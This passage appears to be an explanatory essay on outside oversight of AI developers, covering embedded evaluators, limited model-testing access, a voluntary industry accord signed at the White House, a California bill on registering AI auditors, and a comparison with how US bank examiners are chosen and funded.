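On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. The investigators who visited OpenAI that summer learned a lot by coming back, because they could ask for better data once they knew what was missing. An evaluator who worked there all year might also hear of a decision like the one on June 27 before it caused damage.

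As long as the commitment is voluntary, the company decides whom to admit. A nonprofit can pay for six days of three people's time, but permanent evaluators at several developers would need permanent salaries. If the developers paid those salaries, a long posting could also make the evaluators more sympathetic to the colleagues they saw every day.

Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after Amodei's proposal. METR tested the model's abilities through the interface programmers use to send it questions, which is much less access than the proposal implies. The release came only ten days after the proposal, so it would be unfair to treat the limited access as a broken promise.

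On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) captures the accord's main weakness, which is that it has no legal force. It therefore doesn't stop a company from replacing an auditor it finds too strict.

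State legislators have tried to regulate AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 called for auditors to enrol with a state agency and for a way to report their misconduct. A register could help to remove incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not by itself change who hires them. Even an auditor who follows every rule may want the client's business next year.

A public agency could avoid this problem by choosing the examiners itself and billing the company. American banking already works partly like this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, picks its own examiners and pays for them with fees from the banks. The banks still have some influence, because a national bank can switch to a state charter and stop paying the agency, and critics have long argued that this tempts the agency to be lenient. An AI developer would have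 less leverage if every company that wanted to sell in a country had to pay the same agency. The agency would still have to find examiners who understood the models, and for now many of those people work for the developers.
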